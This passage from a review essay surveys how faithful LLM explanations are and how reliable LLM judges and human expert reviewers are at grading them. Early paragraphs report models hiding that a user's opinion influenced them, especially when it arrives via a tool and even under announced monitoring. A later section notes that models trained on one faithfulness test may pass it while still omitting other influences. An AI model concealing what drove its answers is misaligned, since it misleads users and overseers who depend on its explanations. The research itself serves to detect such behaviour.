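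Every model admitted this less often when the opinion came through a tool than when it came in a message. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) to 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B). Every model also admitted it less often when it had to infer the opinion from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between messages and tools.

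Results are more favourable when the test is whether an explanation helps predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues gave five predictor models a question and another model's answer to it, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a similar question, for example about a patient who differed in one or two respects. The predictors did this with and without the model's explanation:

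normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider lacks. However, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

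### Training models to pass

If software can measure consistency, developers can train models to improve it. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, did this with models that judged whether hotel and product reviews were genuine. They had noticed that GPT-4 could cite a review's positive language as a reason to call it truthful and also as a reason to call it deceptive. Their measure compares the model's odds for its own prediction with and without the explanation:

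consistency score = log(odds with explanation) − log(odds without)

If the odds fall from 4:1 to 1:1 when the model reads the explanation, the score is about −1.4, so the explanation counts against the prediction it is meant to justify. Between 62% and 86% of explanations had negative scores, depending on the model. Some of this may be due to the models' high confidence beforehand, since almost any added text could lower it.

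Zhao and Daumé then trained each model to prefer its highest-scoring explanations. Average consistency improved by 43% to 292%, although Mistral's average stayed negative. To see whether faithfulness had improved too, they trained "student" models on a few of the original model's predictions and explanations, then tested how well the students predicted its other decisions. The students' F1 scores were 1.5 to 9.7 points higher than when they learned from explanations written before the training. So the training also made the explanations more faithful, but only modestly.

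Cheah and colleagues trained two small models on the inserted-word test, rewarding them for mentioning a word only if it had changed their answer. The correlation between a word's influence and its being mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The improvement carried over to new datasets, but poorly to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B became slightly better at mentioning a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3 8B did not. A model trained on one of these tests may therefore pass it and still fail to mention other influences.

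In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned to do this fairly well, but their explanations still didn't mention the words that had changed their answers.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs only with one another and not with the process inside the model. A model could produce its answers and its explanations through different internal processes, and the two could still agree whenever researchers change the input. They therefore regard self-consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so failing a test is evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but passing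 is much weaker evidence that it is faithful.

The researchers also ran several tests on the same 11 models. On one task, the share of explanations from LLaMA 2 7B that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 passed some tests every time and others never, because it tended to give the same answer whatever the researchers changed. The tests therefore can't all measure the same property, though one of them could still be a good measure of faithfulness.

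A failed test does not necessarily mean that the explanation is inaccurate. Parcalabescu and Frank note that an inserted word may shift a model's attention to another part of the input, and an explanation that mentions only that part could then be accurate. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that LLMs can give different answers on different runs, and that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can lower accuracy. Researchers therefore need to repeat each test and measure how often irrelevant edits change the answer before they attribute a failure to the explanation.

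One response is to look inside the model. Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. They say CC-SHAP also measures self-consistency, but is closer to the model's workings. *NeuroFaith* (2025) goes further by identifying the key concepts in an explanation and testing whether they influence the prediction inside the model.

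Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead evaluated the faithfulness tests themselves. They altered two copies of a model so that one treated Berlin as the capital of France and the other treated London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so the explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score that explanation higher for the first copy. All seven tests, including CC-SHAP and the inserted-word test, often did no better than chance.

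A weakness of that result is that, in the main experiments, the researchers assumed each copy really reasoned from its new fact. They changed the facts by stating them in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. They had few alternatives, since human reviewers can't supply the correct labels. Experts could count the false passes for MetaReJ, but researchers can count them for a faithfulness test only in artificial cases where they think they know the model's reasons.

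## Having another model grade the explanation

The checks described so far test an explanation indirectly, but a developer can ask a judge model directly whether the explanation is true and justifies the right conclusion. The developer needs no record of the decision or altered versions of the case, and can reuse much the same prompt for code, medicine or law. This makes a judge model the closest automatic substitute for an expert reader, but its agreement with experts ranges from 96% of cases in one study to little better than chance in another.

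### What the judge sees

A judge model's prompt contains the case, the explanation and a rubric that lists what to grade and how. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) used six yes-or-no criteria to grade explanations of why a program had failed a test. An explanation got one point each for being readable, identifying the right problem, giving a coherent chain of causes, proposing concrete next steps, referring to the actual code, and being brief. Ordinary software measured readability with a formula and counted references to the code, while a language model judged criteria such as whether the diagnosis was right. The three models used (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) each graded their own explanations, which is convenient but lets a model approve its own mistakes.

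Explanations with higher total scores tended to go with more successful repairs, and low-scoring ones could be worse than no explanation. But an explanation that blames the wrong line of code can still score 4 out of 6 if it is readable and brief, mentions two line numbers and recommends a definite fix.

The prompt may also include an answer key. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, Liu and Böhme (2026) tested tools that find and explain security flaws. They gave the judge the official description of each flaw, the programmer's note on the fix, and the fix itself. Without a key, a judge has to supply the answer itself or look it up. Some judges can search the web, and others first write their own answer and compare the explanation with it. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Krumdick and colleagues that, without a correct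 reference answer, judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges can answer themselves.

A judge that sees only the drug X explanation can't discover that the trial measured heart attacks, not strokes, unless it remembers the trial. A judge with the trial report could find the error by reading carefully. If an expert has already noted that the trial did not measure strokes, the judge only has to compare that note with the claim in the explanation.

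### Grading the steps or the whole

A judge can give one grade to the whole explanation, or it can grade each step and let software combine the grades. Step grades help a reviewer find the error, but the overall score then depends on how the software combines them. Suppose a judge grades each step from 0 to 1, and an explanation passes if its overall score is at least 0.5. The table compares a five-step version of the drug X explanation with a correct explanation for another drug, one step of which the judge has misread.

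| Step | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The trial assigned patients at random. | 1 | 1 |
| 2. It compared the drug with a placebo. | 1 | 1 |
| 3. The drug halved the risk of stroke. | 0 (false) | 1 |
| 4. The difference was too large to be chance. | 1 | 0 (true, but misjudged) |
| 5. So the claim is supported. | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the step scores hides a false step, as it did in the evidence score, so both explanations pass. Taking the minimum rejects both, so a single misjudged step is enough to fail a good explanation. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because each rule gives the two explanations the same score. Someone would have to read the two steps that got 0 to tell the explanations apart.

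Scoring an explanation by its lowest-scoring step also makes wrongful rejection more likely as the explanation gets longer. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of correct steps, independently of one another, a correct explanation has a 23% chance of rejection with five steps and a 60% chance with 18. A single grade for the whole explanation avoids both problems but doesn't show which steps the judge checked or how much weight it gave them.

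### Half the grades wrong

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, tested judges of both kinds on CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark of 732 pieces of step-by-step reasoning that models wrote while working on programming tasks. This reasoning comes before the answer rather than after it, but grading it is much like grading an explanation. In 341 cases the model was writing or repairing code, in 139 summarising code, and in 252 deciding whether a program had a bug.

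Three experts independently labelled each item in the last two groups as correct or incorrect, following written rules, and then discussed the roughly 4% they disagreed on. Their initial agreement was almost perfect, with a Fleiss' kappa (a relative of Cohen's kappa for three or more raters) of 0.91 for the summaries and 0.95 for the bugs. The other 341 items already had expert labels from an earlier study.

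Li and colleagues ran three existing evaluators on these items. ReCEval splits the reasoning into small claims, tests them with an entailment model and keeps the lowest scores. CaSE has GPT-4 grade the relevance and coherence of each step, given only the steps before it. SocREval has GPT-4 write its own answer first, then grade the whole piece of reasoning from 1 to 5. (For the longest cases, the researchers replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4.1.)

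The researchers counted a score in the upper half of an evaluator's range as a pass. By that measure, 1,069 grades disagreed with the experts, including 709 false passes and 360 false alarms. If each evaluator graded each item once, almost half of the 2,196 grades were wrong. The evaluators would have passed 63% of the incorrect items and 66% of the correct ones, so a pass was almost no evidence that the reasoning was right.

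GPT-5.2 then read the evaluators' logs and diagnosed each mismatch. People reviewed 65 of its diagnoses and accepted 61. The diagnoses fell into five categories, and one mismatch could belong to several.

| Cause | Evaluators affected (share of cases) | False passes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging without outside evidence | CaSE (44.0%), SocREval (41.6%), ReCEval (14.4%) | 85.4% | 14.6% |
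| Not recognising an unclear task | SocREval (36.5%), CaSE (33.3%), ReCEval (30.2%) | 77.4% | 22.6% |
| Combining step grades badly | ReCEval (70.5%), CaSE (29.5%) | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| Judging against a self-made reference | SocREval (100%) | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Misreading code | ReCEval (100%) | 9.0% | 91.0% |

The cases without outside evidence resemble drug X. In one, a model wrote a ten-step plan to reset Python's logging system while a program was running, and one step called the function "shutdown". According to Python's documentation, a program should call that function only when it exits and should not use the logging system afterward. Every step sounds reasonable to someone who hasn't read the documentation. CaSE marked all ten steps as correct and gave the plan the top score, and SocREval gave it 4 out of 5.

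A reference answer written by the judge is less reliable than it looks, because the judge may make the same mistake as the explainer. One task asked for a function that lists "silenced" arguments, without saying what "silenced" meant. The model assumed that an argument was silenced if its value was False, though False may be the default. SocREval made the same assumption in its own answer, so it gave the reasoning 5 out of 5 without establishing that the assumption was correct.

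Most false alarms from the other two causes were more mechanical. ReCEval gave 0.21 to a correct four-step plan for reading a version number, apparently because its entailment model took successive instructions such as "split" and "convert" for contradictions. CaSE gave 1 out of 3 to a correct analysis in which it had approved 16 of 18 steps. The two steps that sank the analysis were section headings. (The paper describes CaSE's combining rule as an average in one place and as all-or-nothing in another. This case fits the second description.)

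### What searching the web added

Li and colleagues built their own evaluator, VERA, to address these faults. It calls GPT-4o-mini twice. In the first call, the judge reads the whole piece of reasoning, searches the web when it finds a technical claim worth checking, and gives a grade from 1 to 10. In the second, it estimates from 0 to 1 how ambiguous the task is and how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity. VERA then calculates:

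base score = (grade − 1) ÷ 9

penalty = ambiguity × (1 − 2 × handling)

final score = base score − penalty, but never less than 0

The penalty applies only if the ambiguity is at least 0.4 and the handling is below 0.5. For example, one task said that a function should set some options for the R programming language but didn't name them. The model invented three without saying it was guessing. The judge graded the reasoning 6, for a base score of 0.56, and rated the ambiguity at 0.5 and the handling at 0.2. The penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which leaves 0.26. The paper reports 0.47, but both figures are in the lower half of the scale, consistent with the experts' label of incorrect. CaSE had given this reasoning full marks.

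The table shows how well the scores separated correct from incorrect reasoning. Each figure is the chance that a correct item gets a higher score than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Plain GPT-4o-mini judge | Best of six other evaluators | VERA without search | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Fixing reported problems | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
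| Summarising code | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Finding bugs | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Search raised VERA's score on every task, by 0.04 to 0.16. The ambiguity penalty added 0.03 at most. Search helped most with the reported problems, but these come from public software projects whose fixes are also public, so the judge may sometimes have found the fix. On three of the four tasks, VERA without search still beat a plain judge that used the same model, so better prompts probably explain part of the remaining gain.

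VERA still ranked the wrong item higher in 28% to 36% of comparisons. A newer model might well do better than GPT-4o-mini, which was already old when the study appeared. The researchers also chose the ambiguity threshold of 0.4 on the same four datasets, which may have slightly inflated the results.

One of the datasets, the code-writing task, probably can't show whether a judge catches bad reasoning behind a good answer. Li and colleagues compared each evaluator's scores with the labels for the reasoning and with the correctness of the final code, and every evaluator had exactly the same results both ways. This would happen if the two labels agreed on all 230 items. Gull and colleagues had the same difficulty with engineering problems, where knowing whether the final answer was right was almost enough to predict whether experts would call the reasoning sound. They concluded that such overall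 labels can't distinguish good judges of reasoning from bad ones, and used the experts' labels for individual steps instead.

### When a judge with the answer key does well

Liu and Böhme report the highest agreement between a model judge and people. Their judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether each tool's explanation of a possible flaw matched the known flaw. Two doctoral students in security labelled a random sample of 50 explanations without seeing the judge's decisions. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48. Both of its errors were false alarms.

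That figure needs context because most of the explanations did not match the known flaw. The five tools produced 912 explanations, of which 122 matched a known flaw, so a random 50 would contain roughly seven matches. A judge that rejected everything would have agreed with the students about 43 times. Liu and Böhme provide better evidence that the judge rarely accepted wrong explanations. They reread every explanation it had accepted in the whole study and found only one that it should have rejected. The correct explanations it rejected are harder to count, but they affected the results. The best tool, CREED, was scored as missing 11 of the 50 known flaws, but it had explained two of those 11 correctly and the judge had rejected the explanations.

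An answer key does not guarantee this kind of result. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four judges 224 student answers from high-school mathematics exams. For each problem, the judges saw a reference solution and a marking scheme that awarded points for particular steps, and they had to analyse the student's work before marking it. The judges also marked 224 solutions to the same problems written by language models imitating students. Experts had marked both sets in the same way.

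| Judge | Exact mark, students | Exact mark, models | Two or more points off, students | Two or more points off, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human marker, marking 50 of the students' answers blind, gave the same mark as the first 82% of the time and was never two points off, so the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently. No model judge came close to that level of agreement on the students' work.

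Some of the contrast with the security study comes from how agreement was measured. The security judge could only accept or reject, whereas here a judge that awards 7 points when the expert awarded 8 counts as disagreeing. But that doesn't explain the larger errors. Even the best judge was at least two points off on more than a quarter of the students' answers, which in these marking schemes usually means it missed a substantial step or wrongly gave credit for one.

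All four judges did better on solutions written by models than on those written by students, even though Mao and colleagues extracted more passages with errors from the models' solutions (328) than from the students' (278). They found that models tend to make similar mistakes, while students' mistakes are more varied and students' next steps are harder for a language model to predict. Rewriting the text in a different style did not close the gap. The figures for model-written solutions are more relevant to checking LLM explanations. They are better, but Gemini 3 Pro still gave a different mark from the expert on about a third of those solutions.

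The most important difference is probably what the judge had to decide. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off. In 26, the judge and the experts disagreed about how serious an error was, and the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that the student had not done. In 20, the judge accepted gaps in the logic that the experts penalised. The other 18 involved skipped steps or unusual notation. In the security study, GPT-5.4 only had to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same flaw.

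### One judge, two jobs

ENGTRACE allows a cleaner comparison because it gave the same judge an easy task and a hard one on the same engineering problems. A program generates each problem along with a worked solution, so every intermediate value is known. For validation, five models answered 60 problems each, and three experts labelled every step of the 300 answers. Conventional software first searched each answer for the known intermediate values. When it couldn't find one, it passed that quantity's name and value to the judge, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which decided whether the answer contained the quantity in another form.

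The judge did this job fairly well. The software alone had an F1 of 0.926 against the experts' labels, and adding the judge raised this to 0.958. On answers from 11 other models, experts confirmed 83 of the 98 readings where the judge credited a quantity. However, a reference can mislead the judge when a different method also works. In about a third of the readings where the judge marked a quantity as missing, the experts found that the answer's method did not need it.

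For the harder job, the judge received the steps of the worked solution and flagged any step of the answer it considered wrong. Over all answers, 64% of its flags marked real errors. In answers that reached the right result, only 7 of 15 flags did, so a reviewer who followed them up would have wasted about half the effort, though 15 flags are too few for a precise rate. Even combined with a program that rechecked the arithmetic, the judge found only 36% of the wrong steps in these answers.

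Almost all of those wrong steps were slips in calculation, so Gull and colleagues created a set of conceptual errors to test. They took 60 sound answers and misstated a rule, criterion or formula in each, without changing a digit. They counted an error as caught only if a judge flagged the altered step but not the original. None of the four judges labelled more than about a third of the altered steps as errors, even with the worked solution provided. Counting a vague label, "other", raised the best result to 33 of 60. The worked solution was little help, presumably because all the numbers in the altered answer still agreed with it. The drug X explanation contains a similar error, since it gives the correct number but the wrong disease.

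### Agreement between judges

In late 2026, some researchers validated a judge only against another judge. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) had models find the exact lines that make a program exploitable and explain why. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received the known lines, a short reference explanation of the flaw, and the model's explanation, but not the code. It had to decide whether the two explanations described the same cause, as in the security study by Liu and Böhme.

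At a high reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 correctly called 187 of 200 vulnerable functions vulnerable, but in 41 of the 187 it confirmed none of the known lines with an explanation that the judge accepted. Scoring the verdict alone would have given it full credit for all 41. The judge accepted 94% to 99% of explanations of the right line, depending on the model, so these were seldom the problem. It also accepted between 30 and 84 explanations per model setting that named the right cause but pointed to a different line.

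To test whether Sonnet 5.5 favoured models from its own developer, Pinzger and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 grade the same explanations, which Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had written. The two judges agreed on 96% to 98% of them, with a kappa of 0.93 to 0.95. This is good evidence against favouritism, but it doesn't show that experts would agree with either judge. Both judges also relied on the same reference explanations. Opus 5.5 drafted these using the official descriptions and fixes, and two of the researchers checked them and revised the entries for six functions. If Opus 5.5 made the same mistake about a flaw in both the reference and its own explanation, and the researchers missed it, both judges would have accepted the mistake.

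Judges can agree because they are right or because they share an error. PRIMEAPE's twelve judges often made the same mistakes, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. If three judges each accepted 90% of incorrect steps and their errors were independent, a majority vote would accept 97% of those steps, which is worse than using one judge. Requiring all three to approve would lower the figure to 73%. But if the judges tend to overlook the same errors, even that rule would let through close to 90%.

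Gull and colleagues had a panel of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro grade the steps that software had failed to match to the worked solution. Excluding answers by an older model, Llama 3.1 70B, each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. Removing the judge from the same family as the explainer changed the score by at most 0.006, so favouritism was not the cause. Replacing the panel with Grok 4.6, MiniMax M3 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not help either. The method scored 0.379 with two judges from the first panel and 0.378 with all three from the second.

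Adding a different kind of check seems more useful than adding another judge. VERA improved when its judge could search the web. In ENGTRACE, a program rechecked the arithmetic using the numbers on the page, and an expert confirmed 171 of the 189 flags they examined as real errors. But the program flagged none of the 60 misstated rules, so at least about two-thirds of those answers would have passed both the arithmetic check and a judge, whichever of the four judges was used.

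## How reliable manual expert review is

The counts of false passes and false alarms so far rely on the experts being right. When an expert is wrong, a correct result from the automatic check is counted as an error. For example, if a reviewer overlooks the sentence in a trial report that supports an explanation and marks the explanation as wrong, a check that correctly accepted it will be counted as giving a false pass.

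### The TREC citation study

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly comparison of search systems, for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology trains and provides human assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare people with a judge model. The study collected answers from 45 systems on 36 topics, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. The sentences in these answers cited web passages. An assessor read each sentence with the first passage it cited and chose full, partial or no support. GPT-4o chose from the same options, so each of the 10,907 sentence-passage pairs had two labels.

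On 22 of the topics (6,742 pairs), the assessors worked from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's exactly 56% of the time. On the other 14 topics (4,165 pairs), they saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and the two matched 72% of the time. The published totals imply kappas of about 0.33 and 0.57. The assessors were stricter than GPT-4o. When they worked from scratch, they found no support in 35% of pairs, while GPT-4o found none in 18%.

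These differences mattered much less for ranking the systems. Thakur and colleagues scored each system by weighted precision and recall, once with the assessors' labels and once with GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau above 0.79, so roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems were in the same order in both.

To test whether GPT-4o was at fault when its label differed from the human assessor's, the researchers drew 15 disputed pairs at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. In the disputes from the first 22 topics, this reviewer chose GPT-4o's label 51% of the time, the assessor's 31%, and the remaining label 18%.

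The reviewer saw only disputes, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-4o and the assessors made the same mistake. It can still be used to compare them, because the pairs they agreed on would affect both scores equally. Disputes made up 44% of the from-scratch pairs, so over all of those pairs this reviewer would have agreed with GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than with the assessors.

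However, only one person reviewed the disputed pairs, and that person's habits may have decided the result. The reviewer found full support in half of the pairs, whereas the assessors had found no support in 47% of them and GPT-4o had labeled about half of them partial. A stricter reviewer might have sided with the assessors. A second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o even more often than the reviewer did, but it also chose "partial" about half the time, so the two models may share a tendency to choose that label. The study is therefore better evidence that one assessor's label is unreliable in difficult cases than that GPT-4o's label is right. A newer model might well agree with people more often, but that would not make the assessors' labels more reliable.

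### Seeing the automatic label first

Agreement was 16 points higher when the assessors saw GPT-4o's label. The label may have made them look again and find text they had missed, or they may have deferred to it when they were unsure, an effect known as anchoring. The topics also differed between the two conditions, which may explain part of the increase.

The remaining disagreements suggest that anchoring played a part. Pairs in which GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none made up about 6% of the total in both conditions, while all other disagreements fell from 38% to 22%. The assessors apparently kept their own view when the disagreement was large and deferred to GPT-4o when it was small. The extra reviewer chose GPT-4o's label in 52% of these disputes and the assessor's in 37%, which suggests that the assessors also overruled GPT-4o in cases where it was not clearly wrong.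 A cleaner test would give the same pairs to two groups of assessors and show GPT-4o's label to only one group.

Other audits, including the one in *FinReasoning*, have the same weakness. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) describe an audit with several features that favoured agreement, and then a stricter one. They gave AI agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong values. They then used fixed rules to label the log of each run by whether the final answer was right, whether the agent recovered from a wrong value, and whether it re-checked a calculation.

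One of the researchers reviewed 90 of the 180 logs, chose which ones to read, and could see the automatic labels. For 67 of those logs, the reviewer confirmed every label in a single step. These confirmations supplied all 67 comparisons on whether the answer was right, and the reviewer agreed with the software in every one. The reviewer also agreed with the software on recovery in all 19 cases, but the researchers had already revised the recovery rule using some of the same logs, so they describe this figure as an upper bound.

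Two more annotators then labelled 40 randomly chosen logs without seeing earlier labels. They agreed with the software on every final answer, so the quick confirmations were probably correct. On recovery, one agreed with the software in 17 of 20 cases and the other in 17 of 18. The blind annotators read different logs from the first reviewer, so visible labels may not explain the whole drop in agreement.

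### How far reviewers agree, and at what cost

Agreement between reviewers varies widely with the task. Nguyen Tung and colleagues had two programmers independently label each explanation of a program repair. A third joined the discussion if they disagreed or one was unsure. In *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, 2025), students looked for errors in models' answers to questions from a textbook on American civil procedure. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers rated 420 explanations of what a piece of code does, such as how it uses memory. The table compares these studies with the blind annotators' labels for whether an agent had re-checked a calculation.

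| What the reviewers labelled | What they could consult | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,756 explanations of program repairs | The developer's own fix, the bug report and the failing tests | About 91% (implied by the kappa) | 0.78 |
| 10 legal answers | The textbook's answer | Not reported | 0.82 (average of three pairs of students) |
| 420 explanations of code | The code | 83% | 0.50 |
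| 40 agent logs | The right answer and the true calculator values | 75% | 0.29 |

The two highest kappas come from tasks where reviewers could compare the explanation with a known solution. The legal kappa is probably inflated, though, because all ten answers came from Mistral 7B, the smallest model in the study, which Mishra and colleagues chose for its wide range of errors. Annotators found the agents' re-checking difficult to label even with the true values available, because they had to decide what counts as a check. For example, an agent stuck in a loop may repeat a calculation without checking anything.

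The two reviewers in Trad and colleagues' study agreed on 83% of explanations overall, but much less often on those written by the smaller of the two models tested. One reviewer rated 205 of GPT-5.4's 210 explanations fully correct and the other rated 209 fully correct, so they disagreed on at most six. At least 65 of their 71 disagreements were therefore about the 210 explanations from the smaller DeepSeek model, where they agreed at most 69% of the time. One reviewer judged 21% of the DeepSeek explanations incorrect or invented, while the other judged only 7% so. An automatic check tested against the more lenient reviewer's ratings would therefore have only a third as many wrong explanations to catch.

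The kappa is low partly because so many explanations were correct, and two reviewers who both label nearly everything "correct" will often agree by chance. Trad and colleagues calculated the 83% agreement after the reviewers had gone back to the codebook and reconsidered their disagreements, so the reviewers' independent first labels presumably agreed less often.

Review time varies as much as agreement does. The programmers took an average of 183 seconds per label. Labelling all 1,756 explanations twice took 178 hours, which apparently excludes the discussions of disputed cases. Each legal answer took a student 30 to 60 minutes, ten to twenty times as long, because the student had to examine every step and classify its errors. At that rate, reviewing the 120 answers in the manual evaluation once would take 60 to 120 hours. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o evaluate all 875 answers, which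 would have taken one person roughly 440 to 875 hours.

### What experts catch and what they miss

Experts are most useful when an explanation gets the facts right but applies a rule wrongly. In one of the legal questions, Marla has moved from Montana to Denver for a two-year programme and has no definite plans after it ends. The textbook's answer is that she is domiciled in Denver, because her open plans count as an intention to stay there indefinitely. Many models reasoned, plausibly, that she was still domiciled in Montana because the programme would end.

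Most of the errors were misinterpretations like this one. Across the steps leading to the conclusions of the 120 answers, the students recorded 115 misinterpretations, 8 invented facts and 8 irrelevant statements. Mishra and colleagues note that a reader needs the expert's answer to detect a misinterpretation but can find an invented fact by comparing the step with the question. The students' expertise therefore came partly from the textbook, and without it they would probably have accepted many of the misinterpretations, including the argument about Marla's two-year programme.

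Experts also outperformed the best model tested at finding errors on some of the tasks in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), though newer models may have closed the gap. The dataset contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on where they go wrong.

Knowledge of a subject can also cause errors. One TREC assessor marked as fully supported a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles soon after a break-up. The excerpt that Thakur and colleagues print from the cited passage doesn't mention Styles, and they suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they remembered about a topic. Similarly, a cardiologist who remembers another trial in which drug X did prevent strokes might approve the citation without opening it.

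Other mistakes came from careless reading. One answer said Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gives both ages, but the assessor recorded no support. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same, or accepting a sentence without checking its last part.

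Recchia and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues that gives some idea of how much people overlook. People checking summaries found about 50% more flaws when they could read a model's criticisms, so without help they had found at most about two-thirds of the flaws. Showing reviewers criticisms may be safer than showing them a label, because a criticism points to something specific that they can check. It could still draw their attention away from flaws that the model missed.

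The evidence on fluency and fatigue is weaker. In the LSAT experiment described at the start, people often left the AI's wrong answers uncorrected, but they may have been trusting the AI rather than responding to good prose. Fatigue could explain some of the passages that TREC assessors misread, since they had thousands of pairs to assess, but Thakur and colleagues do not report whether errors became more common over time.

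### Errors in the reference explanations

Many automatic checks compare a model's explanation with a reference explanation written by a person. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) tested how sound such references are, using logic problems with human-written solutions. Each step of a solution states a conclusion and lists the premises it relies on. A language model translated the conclusions into formal logic. A program called a solver then tested whether each conclusion followed from its listed premises by assuming that the premises were true and the conclusion was false, and looking for a contradiction.

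Of the 1,305 steps the solver could test, 230 failed. When the researchers retested those 230 against all the premises of the problem, 191 passed, so most of the failed conclusions did follow from the problem, but not from the premises the writer had listed. In one solution, for example, the writer concludes that some German politician sat in two particular parliaments, and cites the premise about the parliaments but not the one that says the man was a German politician. If software scored a model by overlap with this reference, a model that correctly cited both premises would get a precision of only 1/2.

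Ansari and Liza examined the other 39 steps by hand. They attributed 21 to errors in the human reasoning, 11 to the translation into logic, and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's own formulas. One of the human errors involved the premise that a Harry Styles song is not both from the 12th century and classical music that Max listens to. The writer concluded that it was neither, but the premise rules out only the combination.

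These 21 errors were 1.6% of the steps tested, so the human reasoning was mostly sound. But the researchers had already excluded 354 problems because the official answer did not follow from the dataset's formulas, so this error rate applies only to the cleaner part of the data.

### Auditing passes as well as failures

Researchers often check an automatic score by rereading the explanations that failed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where they trained models to describe which kinds of text activate a particular feature inside a language model. GPT-4.1-mini judged each description by its similarity to a reference description written by another language model. The researchers then examined 100 descriptions that had scored zero.

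They classed only about 27% of these as plain errors by the explainer. In 43.5% of cases the reference was vague or wrong, and in 11% the judge had misjudged the similarity. The remaining 18% involved features that activate too rarely to provide enough examples for a good description. The paper also counts this last group as explainer errors in one place, which would raise the total to about 45%. In one case where the reference was wrong, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as marking comparisons and contrasts, but the reference listed it as marking technical terms about computation.

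The researchers conclude that automatic scores may underestimate their explainer. This conclusion depends on the high scores being reliable, but the audit did not include any high scores. They trained the explainer on references from the same source as the ones used for grading, so it may have learned to repeat some of their mistakes, and a description that repeats a wrong reference gets full marks. The judge's instructions were also lenient, telling it to choose the top score when it was unsure between the top two.

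An audit of only the rejections can't reveal false passes. Suppose a check rejects 100 of 1,000 explanations, and experts find that 73 of the 100 were fine. They would get the same result whether the 900 accepted explanations included no wrong ones or 400. Conversely, when Liu and Böhme reread everything their judge had accepted, they could count its false passes but not its false alarms.

Ansari and Liza also sampled 50 steps that had passed and compared them with their translations into logic. They found 46 of the translations faithful. Three of the other four were stronger claims than the original sentences, which alone does not make a bad step pass. The fourth changed the meaning and may have produced a misleading pass. If it did, the same rate across all 1,075 steps that passed would give about 21 misleading passes, as many as the human errors found among the failures, but an estimate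 based on one case in 50 is very uncertain.

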